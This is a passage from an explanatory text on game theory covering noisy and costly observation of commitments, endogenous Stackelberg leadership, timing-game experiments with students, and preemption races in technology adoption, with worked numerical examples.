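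One way to meet both conditions is for the leader to play S with probability 1 − ε. A signal of C is then equally likely to be correct or wrong. The follower always plays S after a signal of S, and plays S after a signal of C with probability (1 − 4ε)/(2 − 4ε). Van Damme and Hurkens call this the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium. In the other mixed equilibrium, the leader plays S with probability ε. The follower always plays C after a signal of C, and plays S after a signal of S with probability 1/(2 − 4ε).

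| Error rate and equilibrium | Leader plays S | Follower plays S after signal S | Follower plays S after signal C | Leader's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, near Stackelberg | 99% | 100% | 49% | 4.78 |
| 1%, near Cournot | 1% | 51% | 0% | 3.22 |
| 10%, near Stackelberg | 90% | 100% | 37.5% | 4.60 |
| 10%, near Cournot | 10% | 62.5% | 0% | 3.40 |

Mixing helps the leader because it makes the signal informative. If the leader sometimes plays C, the follower can no longer dismiss every signal of C as an error. A leader considering a switch from S to C must then account for the follower noticing, which is what makes a visible commitment effective. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, computed the equilibria of Bagwell's example, which has the same structure, and found that the high-commitment equilibrium exists as long as the signal is correct at least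 three quarters of the time.

The game still has three equilibria, so van Damme and Hurkens need a reason to expect the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium. They combine parts of two theories of equilibrium selection, one by Harsanyi and Selten and a later one by Harsanyi alone, and show that the combination selects it. Adolph and Wolfstetter (1996), in *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, call this selection unusual. It discards the pure Cournot equilibrium, in which each player would lose by changing its strategy. Most refinements favour such an equilibrium over one in which a player randomises and is indifferent between its actions.

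Adolph and Wolfstetter also apply Bagwell's argument to an incumbent that faces entrants in a series of markets. David Kreps and Robert Wilson showed in 1982 that such an incumbent can keep most entrants out if there is a small chance that it is bound to fight. Adolph and Wolfstetter suppose instead that the incumbent may be able to commit at the start to a plan for every market, and that entrants see the plan with a small error.

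In the last market where the committed incumbent plans to fight, the entrant still thinks it is probably facing an uncommitted incumbent, because an uncommitted one would have imitated the committed one up to that point. The entrant therefore enters, and the committed incumbent would do better to plan to accommodate it. The same reasoning removes every other fight from the plan, so entry occurs in every market and there is no fighting. Adolph and Wolfstetter exclude commitments to random plans and acknowledge that allowing them might bring back other equilibria.

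The mixed-strategy reply works in many games but not all. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) shows that, with any number of players and no special coincidences among the payoffs, at least one subgame perfect outcome of the game without noise is close to an equilibrium outcome of the game with small noise. *Commitment and observability in a contracting environment* (Bhaskar, 2009) shows that the reply fails when the leader has to buy an essential input from a supplier that sets its own price, because no mixed equilibrium comes close to the outcome that arises when the leader's move is perfectly visible.

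### An experiment with stickers and envelopes

Huck and Müller tested these predictions at Humboldt University in Berlin. They assigned 40 economics students to each of three versions of the game, with error rates of 0%, 1% and 10%. Half the students were leaders and half were followers. They kept the same role for five rounds, with a new, anonymous partner each time.

In the noisy versions, leaders wrote their choice on a sticker and put it inside an envelope. They then drew one of 100 numbered chips, which determined whether the experimenters wrote the true choice or the false one on the outside. Followers decided based on what was written on the outside, then opened the envelope. The table shows how many of the 20 leaders chose S.

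| Error rate | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 17 | 17 | 14 | 14 |
| 1% | 13 | 16 | 18 | 17 | 19 |
| 10% | 7 | 10 | 9 | 11 | 14 |

In Bagwell's pure equilibrium, nobody chooses S in the bottom two rows. At an error rate of 1%, 19 of the 20 leaders chose it by the last round, more than when the followers could see the choice perfectly. Huck and Müller think the students in the version without noise got bored. The leaders in that version chose C 23 times, and earlier punishment by a follower for choosing S could explain only three of those choices.

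The best evidence for Bagwell's prediction comes from the first round at 10%, when 13 of the 20 leaders chose C and half the pairs ended up at the Cournot outcome, but this pattern did not last. Huck and Müller ran another session at 10% with 22 students and ten rounds. Only 3 of the 11 leaders chose S in the first round, but 9 did in each of the last three rounds, and the same two people were the exceptions each time.

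The followers' behavior explains most of this. In the noisy versions, they played C after a signal of S only about 8% of the time, while in Bagwell's equilibrium they would do so every time. Followers treated the signal as the leader's actual choice, and leaders learned to exploit this.

This behaviour fits the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium less well than the leaders' choices alone suggest. In that equilibrium, followers should disregard a signal of C 49% of the time at an error rate of 1%, and 37.5% of the time at 10%. In the experiment, they disregarded 14 of 102 such signals. Many leaders had chosen C in the early rounds, so followers were often right to believe the signal. Huck and Müller also had too few such signals in the final rounds to reject the equilibrium. But a simpler account, in which people believe a signal that is nearly always true, fits the data at least as well. The published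 version, *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (2000), reports on four versions of the game instead of three. It also finds no support for Bagwell's result among experienced players, but the claim of support for the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium no longer appears in its abstract.

### When looking costs something

An entrant may have to pay for market research or an engineer's report to find out exactly what the incumbent has done. Felix Várdy showed in 2004 that even a small observation cost has much the same effect as noise. If Airbus is sure that Boeing will produce, it learns nothing by checking, so it won't pay to check. Boeing's decision then cannot influence Airbus, and both pure equilibria are possible again. Várdy also found that mixed equilibria preserve the value of commitment if the cost is low enough, as van Damme and Hurkens had found for noise.

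Morgan and Várdy (2005), in *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*, show that randomising does not always preserve the leader's advantage. They study contests in which two players spend money or effort to win a prize, such as lobbying for a favourable law, but their argument also works for the quantity game without fixed costs. Suppose the follower checks the leader's output with some probability, and otherwise produces a fixed amount. The leader's expected profit then rises smoothly to a single peak as its output increases, and falls after that. Since one output is better than all the others, the leader will not randomise, and the follower can calculate that output without looking. The follower therefore never pays to observe it, and the outcome is Cournot however low the cost of observation.

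*The Fragility of Commitment* extends this result to standard models of quantity competition and to price competition between firms with different products. The result does not carry over directly to entry deterrence, because the leader's profit jumps at the output that keeps out an entrant that observes it. Profit then has two peaks as output varies, and a leader might be willing to randomise between them.

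Morgan and Várdy also find an exception. The leader keeps the full value of its commitment if the follower can pay a low enough price to see a result that depends on both the leader's action and luck. In a long-jump contest, for example, the second competitor sees how far the first one jumped but not how hard she tried. Because luck affects the distance, it is worth knowing even if her effort was entirely predictable. Similarly, an entrant might be sure that an incumbent has built a factory and still pay to learn how well it works.

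Another reply, Pelosse's *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, lets the follower choose how accurate a signal of the leader's effort to buy, with perfect accuracy prohibitively expensive. The pure equilibria are still the same as in a simultaneous contest. But if the leader is the favourite to win, there is also a mixed equilibrium in which it does better than it would if its effort were visible.

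### Doubt about the leader, and clear sight

All the negative results require the follower to be certain of what the leader will do before it has any evidence. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, argue that followers rarely have this certainty. A follower may be unsure of the leader's preferences, beliefs or rationality, and any such doubt makes information about the leader's action valuable. *The Fragility of Commitment* similarly finds that commitment regains its value in models where players usually choose the better action but sometimes make mistakes.

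The doubt has to be large enough relative to the noise in the reports. Suppose Airbus thinks that Boeing may be bound to produce whatever its profits, perhaps by a government contract. As in the simultaneous game, Airbus stays out only if it is more than 20/21 sure that Boeing is producing. If reports are wrong 1% of the time, Airbus will stay out after a report that Boeing is producing only if it already thought the chance of this was above about 17%. If reports are wrong 0.1% of the time, a prior chance of 2% is enough. When the chance that Boeing is bound to produce is above these levels, Airbus would act on a report that Boeing is producing, so Boeing produces even if it is not bound to, and its monopoly is again the only outcome.

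Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer also study a follower that sees the leader's action perfectly with probability p and otherwise sees nothing. The follower knows whether it has seen the action, but the leader does not. In their example, each firm earns 6 in the Cournot outcome, while the leader earns 7 and the follower 2 in the Stackelberg outcome. If p is at most 2/3, the leader chooses its Cournot action in the only pure equilibrium. If p is at least 3/4, it chooses its Stackelberg action and earns 7, again in the only pure equilibrium. Between these values there is no pure equilibrium.

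In the aircraft game, a much smaller probability is enough. If Airbus sees Boeing produce, it stays out. Boeing therefore expects at least 100p − 5(1 − p) from producing, which is positive if p exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. Boeing then produces for certain, and Airbus stays out even when it sees nothing. A 5% chance of being seen clearly helps Boeing more than a report that is right 99% of the time, because Airbus cannot dismiss what it has seen as an error. Evidence that is often missing but never false, such as a photograph of a finished production line, has the same effect.

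### Continuous quantities and signals with limits

The same distinction matters when firms can choose any output. Giovanni Maggi published a version of Bagwell's result for this case in 1999, and Greinecker, Meier and Podczeck revisit it in *Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games* (2026). The follower's signal falls within a band around the leader's true output, and signals near the edges of the band are very unlikely.

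Maggi proved that the leader chooses its Cournot output in every pure equilibrium. Suppose the follower expects some other output, and so gives the same reply to every signal in the band around that output. If the leader moves its output slightly towards the Cournot level, almost all the signals the follower could receive are still inside the band and get the same reply. The leader gains from the change, and the risk of a signal outside the band is too small to offset the gain.

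But the follower's behaviour in such an equilibrium may be unreasonable. Suppose both firms are expected to produce 4 and the signal is always within 0.1 of the truth. If the leader produces 6 instead, the follower receives a signal between 5.9 and 6.1, which it could not receive if the leader had produced 4. A follower that still produced 4 would be ignoring proof that the leader had deviated. If it responds sensibly, it produces about 3, and the leader earns nearly 18 instead of 16.

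The sequential equilibrium refinement rules out such behaviour by requiring each player to respond optimally to everything it could observe, including what it would observe only after an unexpected move. It had no standard definition for games in which players choose from a continuous range, but Greinecker and colleagues define it for those in which information changes smoothly with past actions. They prove that if the band is narrow enough, the leader earns nearly its full Stackelberg profit or more in every sequential equilibrium. By Maggi's result, none of these equilibria can be in pure strategies.

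In Bagwell's original model, where any signal can follow any action, this refinement rules out nothing. The leader's advantage is therefore secure if errors are small in size, but it is not enough for them to be rare. The proof assumes that profits change smoothly with output, so it covers an incumbent and a rival that share a market but not an entrant that can avoid a fixed cost by staying out.

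### Seeing plans that can still change

Firms often see each other's preparations well before either commits. For example, Airbus might learn that Boeing is recruiting engineers for a project it could still cancel. *Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games with Planned Actions and Scouting* (Kuhle, 2026) studies this kind of observation in the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters do best by hunting a stag together but can each catch a hare alone. Each hunter chooses which animal to prepare for and gets a noisy signal of the other's preparations. They then decide whether to go ahead or spend time starting again, and the hunt begins only when both agree to go ahead.

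Neither hunter can act as a first mover, because either can change plans after being seen. If the hunters make no mistakes, hunting stags and hunting hares are both still equilibria. Scouting starts to matter when hunters occasionally prepare for the stag by mistake. A hunter can then prepare for the stag every time and refuse to start until the other appears to have done the same.

In one of Kuhle's examples, the hunters get 4 each from a stag and 2.9 each if both hunt hares. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets 0.1, while the other gets 3. Suppose one of them prepares for the stag by mistake 1% of the time and then goes ahead regardless. If scouting is 99.99% accurate and each delay reduces payoffs by 0.01%, waiting for such a mistake gives an expected payoff of about 3.92. This is more than 2.9, so hunting hares is no longer an equilibrium. If scouting is 99% accurate and each delay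 reduces payoffs by 1%, waiting gives only 1.37. Kuhle proves that as scouting becomes nearly perfect and the loss from delay approaches zero, the hunters end up with the stag almost every time in every equilibrium.

This result depends on each hunter's power to refuse. If either could force the hunt to begin without reducing its own payoff, all the original equilibria would return. In the aircraft game, neither firm needs the other's permission to produce. Even if it did, the firms would still have no outcome they both prefer, and a firm whose rival was about to take the market would lose nothing by refusing. Reports of Boeing's preparations may change what Airbus expects, but they do not make Boeing the leader while it can still cancel.

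## Who becomes the leader when either firm could move first

Krugman assumed that Boeing had a head start, and in most models of commitment the leader is likewise fixed in advance. In a new market, though, both firms may be able to commit early. Suppose Boeing and Airbus can each commit to producing the aircraft this year or wait until next year, and a firm that waits sees whether its rival has committed. If both wait, they play the simultaneous game next year, and each firm's expected payoff in the mixed equilibrium of that game is 0.

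| | Airbus commits | Airbus waits |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing commits | −5, −5 | 100, 0 |
| Boeing waits | 0, 100 | 0, 0 |

These are the payoffs of the original aircraft game, with "commits" in place of "produces" and "waits" in place of "stays out". The game again has two pure equilibria, one with each firm as leader, and a mixed equilibrium in which both firms usually commit and lose money. The payoffs don't determine which firm leads, just as they didn't determine which firm entered in the original game.

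According to van Damme and Hurkens (1996), in *Endogenous Stackelberg Leadership*, Schelling warned in 1960 that both sides will want to commit, but that each gains by committing only if the other does not. A party may therefore hold back for fear that both will commit. In the quantity game, the margin per unit is 12 minus total output. If the fixed cost F is 4, a single leader produces 8, keeps its rival out and earns 28. If both firms commit to 8, each loses 36. If neither commits, each earns 12.

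### Two timing games

In 1990 Jonathan Hamilton and Steven Slutsky proposed two games in which firms choose when to act. In the first, the game of observable delay, each firm announces whether it will produce early or late. After hearing both announcements, the firms choose their outputs in the announced order. With no fixed cost, they earn Stackelberg profits if one goes first and Cournot profits if they choose at the same time.

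| | Firm 2 early | Firm 2 late |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 early | 16, 16 | 18, 9 |
| Firm 1 late | 9, 18 | 16, 16 |

Each firm earns more by going early, whatever its rival announces, so both go early and neither leads. The same happens at F = 4, where a firm that goes early rather than late earns 12 instead of 0 if its rival goes early, and 28 instead of 12 if its rival goes late. The firms share the market, although either could have kept the other out by leading.

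Hamilton and Slutsky assumed that the simultaneous game has only one equilibrium. The aircraft game has several, so if both firms move early, it is still undetermined which equilibrium they will reach.

In the second game, action commitment, a firm can go early only by choosing its output, and it doesn't know whether its rival is doing the same. If it waits, it sees any output its rival has chosen. If both wait, they produce the Cournot outputs. With no fixed cost, this game has three pure equilibria:

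- Firm 1 commits to 6, and firm 2 waits and produces 3.
- Firm 2 commits to 6, and firm 1 waits and produces 3.
- Both firms commit to 4.

If both firms wait, either could raise its profit from 16 to 18 by committing to 6, so this is not an equilibrium. Both committing to 4 is an equilibrium, but waiting is never worse for a firm than committing to 4, and it is better if the rival commits to any other output. A firm that waits can choose its best reply to the rival's output, and it still earns 16 if the rival waits too. Hamilton and Slutsky therefore discarded the equilibrium in which both commit to 4. The two that remain each have a leader, but there is no way to tell which firm it will be.

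The two games give different results because of what an early firm knows when it sets its output. After an announcement, a firm that finds its rival is also early can still cut its output to 4, which it could not do if it had already committed to 6.

Hamilton and Slutsky may have discarded the Cournot equilibrium too hastily. Suppose committing early has a small cost, such as the cost of storing the output. Both firms committing to 4 units is then no longer an equilibrium, because each could save the cost by waiting. But *Randomized Strategy Equilibrium and Simultaneous-Move Outcome in the Action Commitment Game* (Matsumura, Murooka and Ogawa, 2009) shows that there is a mixed equilibrium near it. If the cost is 0.1, each firm commits 58% of the time, to about 4.4 units. If it is 0.01, each commits 84% of the time, to about 4.1. As the cost approaches zero, the mixed equilibrium approaches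 the Cournot equilibrium.

Predicting the order of moves also requires an assumption about how each firm's profit depends on its rival's action. In the quantity game, a firm's best reply to a larger output is always a smaller one. Amir (1995), in *Endogenous Timing in Two-Player Games*, shows with a counterexample that best replies that always move in one direction are not enough to predict who leads. Each firm's profit must also always rise, or always fall, as its rival's action increases, because a leader needs to know how its rival will respond and whether that response will help or hurt it. The quantity game meets this condition, since a cut in the rival's output always raises a firm's profit.

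Rota-Graziosi's *Endogenous timing game with non-monotonic reaction functions* (2010) extends the analysis to games such as contests, where a player's best reply can switch between rising and falling as the other player's action increases. He finds that whether players have a first-mover advantage or an incentive to move second depends only on how each player's action affects the other's payoff.

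### Which firm takes the smaller risk by leading

If one firm has lower costs, risk dominance may settle which of them leads. Van Damme and Hurkens apply it to the action commitment game. Let a firm's margin be a minus total output, and its rival's be b minus total output, so that the firm with lower costs has the larger number. If the firm leads with output q, its rival replies with (b − q)/2, and the firm's profit is q(2a − b − q)/2. This is highest at q = (2a − b)/2. The firm's profit in each situation is:

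- (2a − b)²/8 if it leads;
- (2a − b)²/9 in the Cournot outcome;
- (3a − 2b)²/16 if it follows;
- (a − b)(2a − b)/4 if both firms commit to their leader outputs.

Suppose firm 1's number is 10 and firm 2's is 12. Firm 1 would produce 4 if it led, and firm 2 would produce 7 if it led. If each firm can only commit to its leader output or wait, the payoffs are as follows.

| | Firm 2 commits to 7 | Firm 2 waits |
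|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 commits to 4 | −4, 7 | 8, 16 |
| Firm 1 waits | 2.25, 24.5 | 7.11, 21.78 |

When firm 1 leads, it would lose 0.89 by waiting, and firm 2 would lose 9 by also committing. The product of these deviation losses is 8.0. When firm 2 leads, it would lose 2.72 by waiting, and firm 1 would lose 6.25 by also committing, for a product of about 17.0. Leadership by firm 2, the low-cost firm, is risk dominant because its product is larger.

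Van Damme and Hurkens explain that the high-cost firm gains less from leading and loses more if both firms commit. In this example, the difference in gains from leading matters more. If both commit, firm 1 earns less than firm 2 (−4 against 7), but firm 2 gives up more compared with following. Firm 2 is still more willing to commit because leading is worth three times as much to it. Firm 1 should commit only if it thinks the chance that firm 2 will commit is below about 12%, while firm 2's threshold is 23%.

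### What the tracing procedure adds

The two-by-two game leaves out most of the firms' options. A firm worried about a collision could reduce the damage by committing to less than its full leader output. With such choices available, comparing products of deviation losses can give the wrong answer, so van Damme and Hurkens had to use the full definition of risk dominance. That definition relies on Harsanyi and Selten's tracing procedure, a model of how players might reason their way from uncertainty to an equilibrium.

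Each firm first predicts what its rival would do if the rival were unsure which of them would lead. It treats every probability the rival might assign to this as equally likely, and works out the rival's best choice for each one. With margins of 10 and 12, firm 2 would commit if it put the chance of firm 1 leading below 43%, and firm 1 would commit if it put the chance of firm 2 leading below 17%. Firm 1 therefore starts out believing that firm 2 will commit with probability 43%, and firm 2 starts out believing that firm 1 will commit with probability 17%. Both limits are higher than in the two-by-two game because the firms can now commit to smaller outputs.

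Given these beliefs, firm 1 expects 5.8 from waiting and at most 5.6 from committing, so it waits. Firm 2 expects 21.1 from waiting and 22.4 from committing to an output of about 6.2, so it commits. The procedure gradually shifts weight from each firm's initial belief to its rival's actual plan. Firm 1 keeps waiting, firm 2 becomes surer of this and raises its output to 7, and the process ends with firm 2 as leader.

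If costs are closer, both firms may initially plan to commit. Van Damme and Hurkens prove that the high-cost firm then drops this plan first, so the low-cost firm still leads. Total output and joint profit are higher than if the high-cost firm led. In the example, output is 8.5 instead of 8, and joint profit is 26.75 instead of 24.

In this game, the tracing procedure gives the same answer as the two-by-two table. Van Damme and Hurkens report that the two methods disagree when firms set prices. The low-cost firm still leads in the risk-dominant equilibrium, but the product of deviation losses is larger for the equilibrium in which the high-cost firm leads.

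Their theorem assumes the follower always stays in the market, so it does not cover entry deterrence. The two-by-two calculation suggests a similar result may hold there. Suppose both firms have a margin of 12 minus total output, but firm 1's fixed cost is 4 and firm 2's is 6.25. Firm 1 can keep firm 2 out by producing 7, while firm 2 would have to produce 8 to keep firm 1 out. The product of deviation losses is about 575 if firm 1 leads and 400 if firm 2 does, which favours the firm with the lower fixed cost as leader.

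Whether the low-cost firm becomes the leader depends on how many chances the firms have to commit. With one extra period, the low-cost firm waits because it knows it will lead in the next period if neither firm commits now. The high-cost firm can therefore safely commit immediately. Adding another period reverses the result again. Van Damme and Hurkens take this as a sign that a few fixed dates are a poor model of commitment. Economists have also studied races in continuous time. If the firms' costs are equal, the procedure selects neither firm and leads to a mixed equilibrium.

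Stackelberg thought that theory could not generally determine the leader, but he picked one in a numerical example. One firm had lower running costs than its rival but higher fixed costs, which it could not avoid. If both firms tried to lead, this firm would lose 487.50 and its rival 593.75, so Stackelberg expected it to outlast its rival. Van Damme and Hurkens point out that if this firm's fixed costs had been much higher, the same argument would have picked the other firm.

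### When firms would rather follow

Firms that compete on price may each want the other to lead. If one firm sells tea, another sells coffee, and they set prices simultaneously, each charges 8 and earns 64, as happened after the incumbent withdrew its coffee. If the tea firm goes first, it charges about 8.57, because it knows that the coffee firm will respond to a higher price by raising its own. The coffee firm then charges 8.14. The tea firm earns 64.3 as the leader, and the coffee firm earns 66.3 as the follower.

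When firms compete on price and the best reply to a higher price is a higher price, moving in sequence raises both prices. Both firms gain, but the follower gains more because it can undercut the leader. Esther Gal-Or showed in 1985 that identical firms prefer to follow in such games.

If these firms announce when they will set their prices, there are two equilibria, one with each firm as leader. Each firm prefers to follow if its rival goes early, and would rather lead than set prices simultaneously if its rival goes late. When firms choose quantities instead, both go early and neither leads. The conflict also differs, because with prices each firm wants the other to go first.

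*Second-mover advantage and price leadership in Bertrand duopoly* (2006) shows that a firm whose costs are far enough below its rival's has a first-mover advantage even when the firms compete on price. Van Damme and Hurkens find that when the cost difference is small, the high-cost firm can earn more than the low-cost leader by following it. Following is attractive only if the follower remains in the market, because a firm that the leader's commitment would keep out earns nothing by waiting.

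### When a firm knows more than its rival

A firm that knows more about demand than its rival may have to lead even when it would earn more on average if both firms were required to choose simultaneously. Van Damme and Hurkens describe a model by George Mailath (1993) in which only the informed firm can choose to go first, and it does so in the only equilibrium that satisfies a standard test of reasonable beliefs.

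Suppose, for example, that the margin is 18 minus total output when demand is high and 6 minus total output when demand is low. The two are equally likely, and only firm 1 knows which holds. If the firms choose output simultaneously, firm 2 produces 4. Firm 1 produces 7 when demand is high, earning 49, and 1 when it is low, earning 1, for an average profit of 25.

If firm 1 can move first, it can commit to an output of 3 when demand is low. If firm 2 takes this as a sign of low demand, it produces 1.5 and firm 1 earns 4.5 instead of 1. Firm 2 has good reason to believe the signal, because when demand is high, firm 1 would earn only 40.5 by committing to 3, less than the 49 it gets from simultaneous play. But if firm 1 leads whenever demand is low, firm 2 will take waiting as a sign of high demand and produce more. When demand is high, firm 1 would then earn 36 by waiting and 40.5 by leading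 with an output of 9, so it leads in that case too. Its average profit falls from 25 to 22.5. Firm 1 would be better off without the option to lead, but it can't credibly promise not to use it when demand is low.

The leader may also have to distort its output. Suppose the margin is 16 minus total output when demand is high and 8 minus total output when demand is low. A leader facing low demand would like to produce 4, but a leader facing high demand would also want to produce 4 to make the follower think demand was low. To be believed when demand is low, the leader has to cut its output to about 3.1. Gal-Or (1987), in *First Mover Disadvantages with Private Information*, found that leaders cut output in this way to signal low demand, and that the follower ends up better off than the leader over a wide range of conditions.

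### Experiments on timing

Huck, Müller and Normann tested the action commitment game on 70 students at Humboldt University in Berlin (*To commit or not to commit*, 1999; journal version 2002). The margin was 24 minus total output, so the predicted outputs are twice those in the running example. A leader should produce 12 and earn 72, and a follower should produce 6 and earn 36. In the Cournot outcome, each firm produces 8 and earns 64. Thirty students played 30 rounds with outputs from 3 to 15, and the other 40 played ten rounds in which they could choose only 6, 8 or 12. Each student had a new, randomly chosen partner every round.

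The predicted kind of leadership occurred in only 5.4% of markets in the larger game and 5% in the smaller one, while the Cournot outcome occurred in 14.4% and 45%. In the larger game, students committed early 61% of the time, but fewer than a tenth of these commitments were to a quantity of 12.

Followers made leading unprofitable. In the first half of the larger game, they produced roughly the same amount whatever the leader did. In the second half, they produced more when the leader had produced more, although their best reply was to produce less. The fitted line for those rounds implies that a follower would respond to 12 with about 10, when the best reply was 6. In the smaller game, followers punished 17 of the 27 leaders who chose 12. A follower who responded to 12 with 8 instead of 6 reduced their own payoff by 4 and the leader's by 24. Students who committed to 12 in the larger game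 earned 32.5 on average, while those who committed to 8 earned 59.4.

Coordination was part of the problem, because the firms were identical and nothing marked either as the leader. But students rarely collided in the smaller game and still avoided leading. Unequal costs didn't help much either. When Fonseca, Huck and Normann tested van Damme and Hurkens's version of the game in 2005, simultaneous play was still the most common result.

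Fonseca, Müller and Normann (2006), in *Endogenous timing in duopoly*, tested the game of observable delay, which should have avoided these problems. It has a single equilibrium, in which both firms move early and earn the same amount. Seventy students at Royal Holloway played 30 rounds with almost the same payoffs as in the larger Berlin game. Fifty had a new partner each round, and 20 kept the same one.

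Many students still chose to move late. The share of early choices rose from 57% in the first ten rounds to 72% in the last ten among students with changing partners, but stayed at about half among those with fixed partners.

| Timing | Predicted profits | Average profits, last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Both early | 64, 64 | 56.2, 56.2 |
| One early, one late (leader first) | 72, 36 | 48.7, 46.3 |
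| Both late | 64, 64 | 55.9, 55.9 |

Because followers again produced too much, students who led earned less than students in pairs where both went late, although in theory they should have earned more. Students therefore did better by matching their partner's timing, which made both going late an equilibrium too. Fonseca and colleagues also think that some people like to wait. Some students wrote afterwards that they had gone late to react to the other firm, even though this put them at a disadvantage.

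The Cournot outcome occurred in 16.0% of these markets, close to the 14.4% in the larger Berlin game, although the theory predicts the Cournot outcome in one experiment and a leader in the other. This suggests that the timing rules mattered less than how the students felt about leading and being led.

Delay was also common when firms set prices, even though both firms should then prefer having a leader to moving simultaneously. In an experiment reported in *Endogenous Price Leadership with Asymmetric Costs* (2019), low-cost firms went first more often than high-cost firms, as risk dominance predicts. But with changing partners, both firms waited 61% of the time, and the low-cost firm led in only 23% of markets. With fixed partners, the low-cost firm led in 44% of markets, about as often as both firms waited. Firms that went first mostly chose prices close to the simultaneous-move prices,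 so firms had little to lose by waiting.

One explanation for the punishment is inequality aversion, a dislike of earning a different amount from others. A follower who dislikes earning 36 while the leader earns 72 may accept a smaller profit to narrow the gap. Carvalho and Santos-Pinto (2013), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Behavior in the Action Commitment Game*, describe earlier work by Santos-Pinto showing that strong enough inequality aversion rules out the equilibria with a leader. Inequality aversion can also support collusion, or even large outputs by both firms, but it does not explain why both would wait.

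Carvalho and Santos-Pinto propose that people reason only a few steps ahead. In their model, the simplest players choose at random. Players one step up assume everyone else does this and see no point in trying to influence them, so they wait and respond to what the rival does. When two of these players meet, both wait and then produce 8. Players who reason two steps expect some rivals to choose at random and others to wait. If they think enough rivals will wait, they commit to 10, which is less than a full leader's output because some rivals won't respond to the commitment.

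This accounts for the delays and the many early commitments to 10 in the Berlin experiment. It does not explain why 8 was also a popular early choice, unless players make mistakes. The average depth of reasoning that best fits the first five rounds is 1.29 steps, but without mistakes, two-step players would commit only if the average were above about 1.58. With mistakes included, the model fits the data better than one that combines equilibrium play with random choices.

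Limited reasoning is a less convincing explanation for the followers' behaviour. They could already see the leader's output and needed only to look at the payoff table to find their best reply. In the larger game, their choices also moved further from the best reply as they gained experience.

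## Preemption races and the price of being first

The two-period timing games let a firm choose only between early and late. In many markets firms can enter at any date, and waiting has its own value because technology gets cheaper or demand grows. A firm that preempts gives up some of this value by acting earlier than it otherwise would, so that a rival does not act first.

Suppose two firms can enter a new market. As in the quantity game, a firm earns 36 a year while alone and 16 a year when both are in. Entry costs 400 today, and the cost falls at 10% a year. The firms discount future money at 10% a year, and values below are discounted to today unless stated otherwise.

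A firm that delays entry for a year saves 10% of the cost in interest and another 10% because the cost falls, so it should enter when the yearly profit it would gain reaches 20% of the cost. The second firm to enter gains 16 a year, so it waits until the cost is 80, at about year 16.1, and is worth 16. A firm that is sure of being first gains 36 a year, so it enters when the cost is 180, at about year 8.0, and is worth 41.

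### Dates fixed in advance

Reinganum (1981), in *On the diffusion of new technology*, studied this trade-off for two firms that can adopt a cost-cutting technology. Each firm commits to an adoption date at the outset. Hoppe (2002), in *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*, points out that this amounts to assuming that neither firm ever learns what the other has done. The game is therefore simultaneous, even if the firms adopt the technology years apart.

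In the entry example, the game has two pure equilibria. In each, one firm enters at year 8.0 and the other at year 16.1, and either firm can be the leader. The leader is worth 41 and the follower 16, but the follower would not gain by entering at year 7. Its rival would still enter at year 8.0, so the firm would have the market to itself for only a year and be worth about −10.

*Market Structure and the Diffusion of New Technology* extends the result to many firms. Even identical firms with perfect information adopt a new technology one after another, because it is worth less to a firm when more of its rivals already have it.

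Fixed dates are realistic when changing them is expensive. *A Reverse War of Attrition* (Stańczak and Struski, 2026) gives the examples of manufacturers that book crews and parts for a maintenance shutdown, and retailers whose promotions depend on agreements with suppliers. An entrant that has not yet spent anything can usually change its plans more easily.

### Why the ability to react starts a race

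In *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985), each firm sees its rival's adoption and can react at once. If one firm enters at year 7, the other no longer wants to enter at year 8.0, when it would pay 180 for profits worth only 160. It waits until year 16.1 instead, which makes the early firm worth about 40 rather than −10.

Reinganum's leader is safe from preemption at year 8.0 only because it will enter then even if its rival is already in the market. Once firms can change their plans, this threat is no longer credible, and subgame perfection rules it out. The table shows each firm's value if the first entry occurs at a given date and any follower responds optimally.

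| First entry | Leader | Follower | Each firm, if both enter then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2 | −13 | 16 | −137 |
| Year 3.6 | 16 | 16 | −84 |
| Year 5 | 31 | 16 | −50 |
| Year 8.0 | 41 | 16 | −9 |
| Year 12 | 32 | 16 | 12 |
| Year 16.1 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

If one firm plans to enter at year 8.0, the other does better by entering just before it. The first firm then wants to enter slightly earlier still, and the same reasoning applies until year 3.6, when leading and following are both worth 16 and neither firm wants to enter earlier. The first firm enters at year 3.6, the second still enters at year 16.1, and the leader has lost its entire advantage of 25. Fudenberg and Tirole call this rent equalisation, and show that it holds for two firms but not generally for more than two.

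The leader pays 280 to enter. Waiting another year would save it about 56 in costs and forgo only 36 in profit, but it enters anyway because its rival would otherwise enter first.

The race stops while both firms still expect a profit because the loser can enter later and make money. If the market could never support a second firm, the loser would get nothing, and the firms would race until leading was also worth nothing. That happens at about year 1.1, when entry costs 360. The firms also expect to earn nothing in the aircraft game's mixed equilibrium, but there it is because the losses when both enter cancel the gains from entering alone.

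Consumers benefit from the race. With the demand in the quantity game, consumers gain 18 a year when a monopolist produces 6. The race brings this gain forward from year 8.0 to year 3.6, which is worth 45 to them and exceeds the firms' loss of 25. This need not be true in other markets. *Market-Entry Sequencing under Uncertainty* (Chevalier-Roignant, Huchzermeier and Trigeorgis, 2010) shows that society may be worse off when firms can observe and react to each other's entry.

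A preemption race can slow when firms are unsure how capable their rivals are of innovating. Hoppe describes a 1992 result by Hendricks in which this uncertainty delays the first adoption and lets the leader keep some of its advantage.

### What happens if both firms enter at once

The firms are identical, so the argument for entering at year 3.6 applies to both. If both entered then, each would be worth −84. A complete theory has to explain how they avoid entering at the same time.

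Ordinary mixed strategies don't work here. A firm is willing to enter at year 3.6 only if it would otherwise lose the lead immediately, but in continuous time there is no next moment at which its rival could take over. Steg (2016), in *On Preemption in Discrete and Continuous Time*, explains that the rival would have to enter at an infinite rate just after that date, which an ordinary probability distribution over dates cannot represent.

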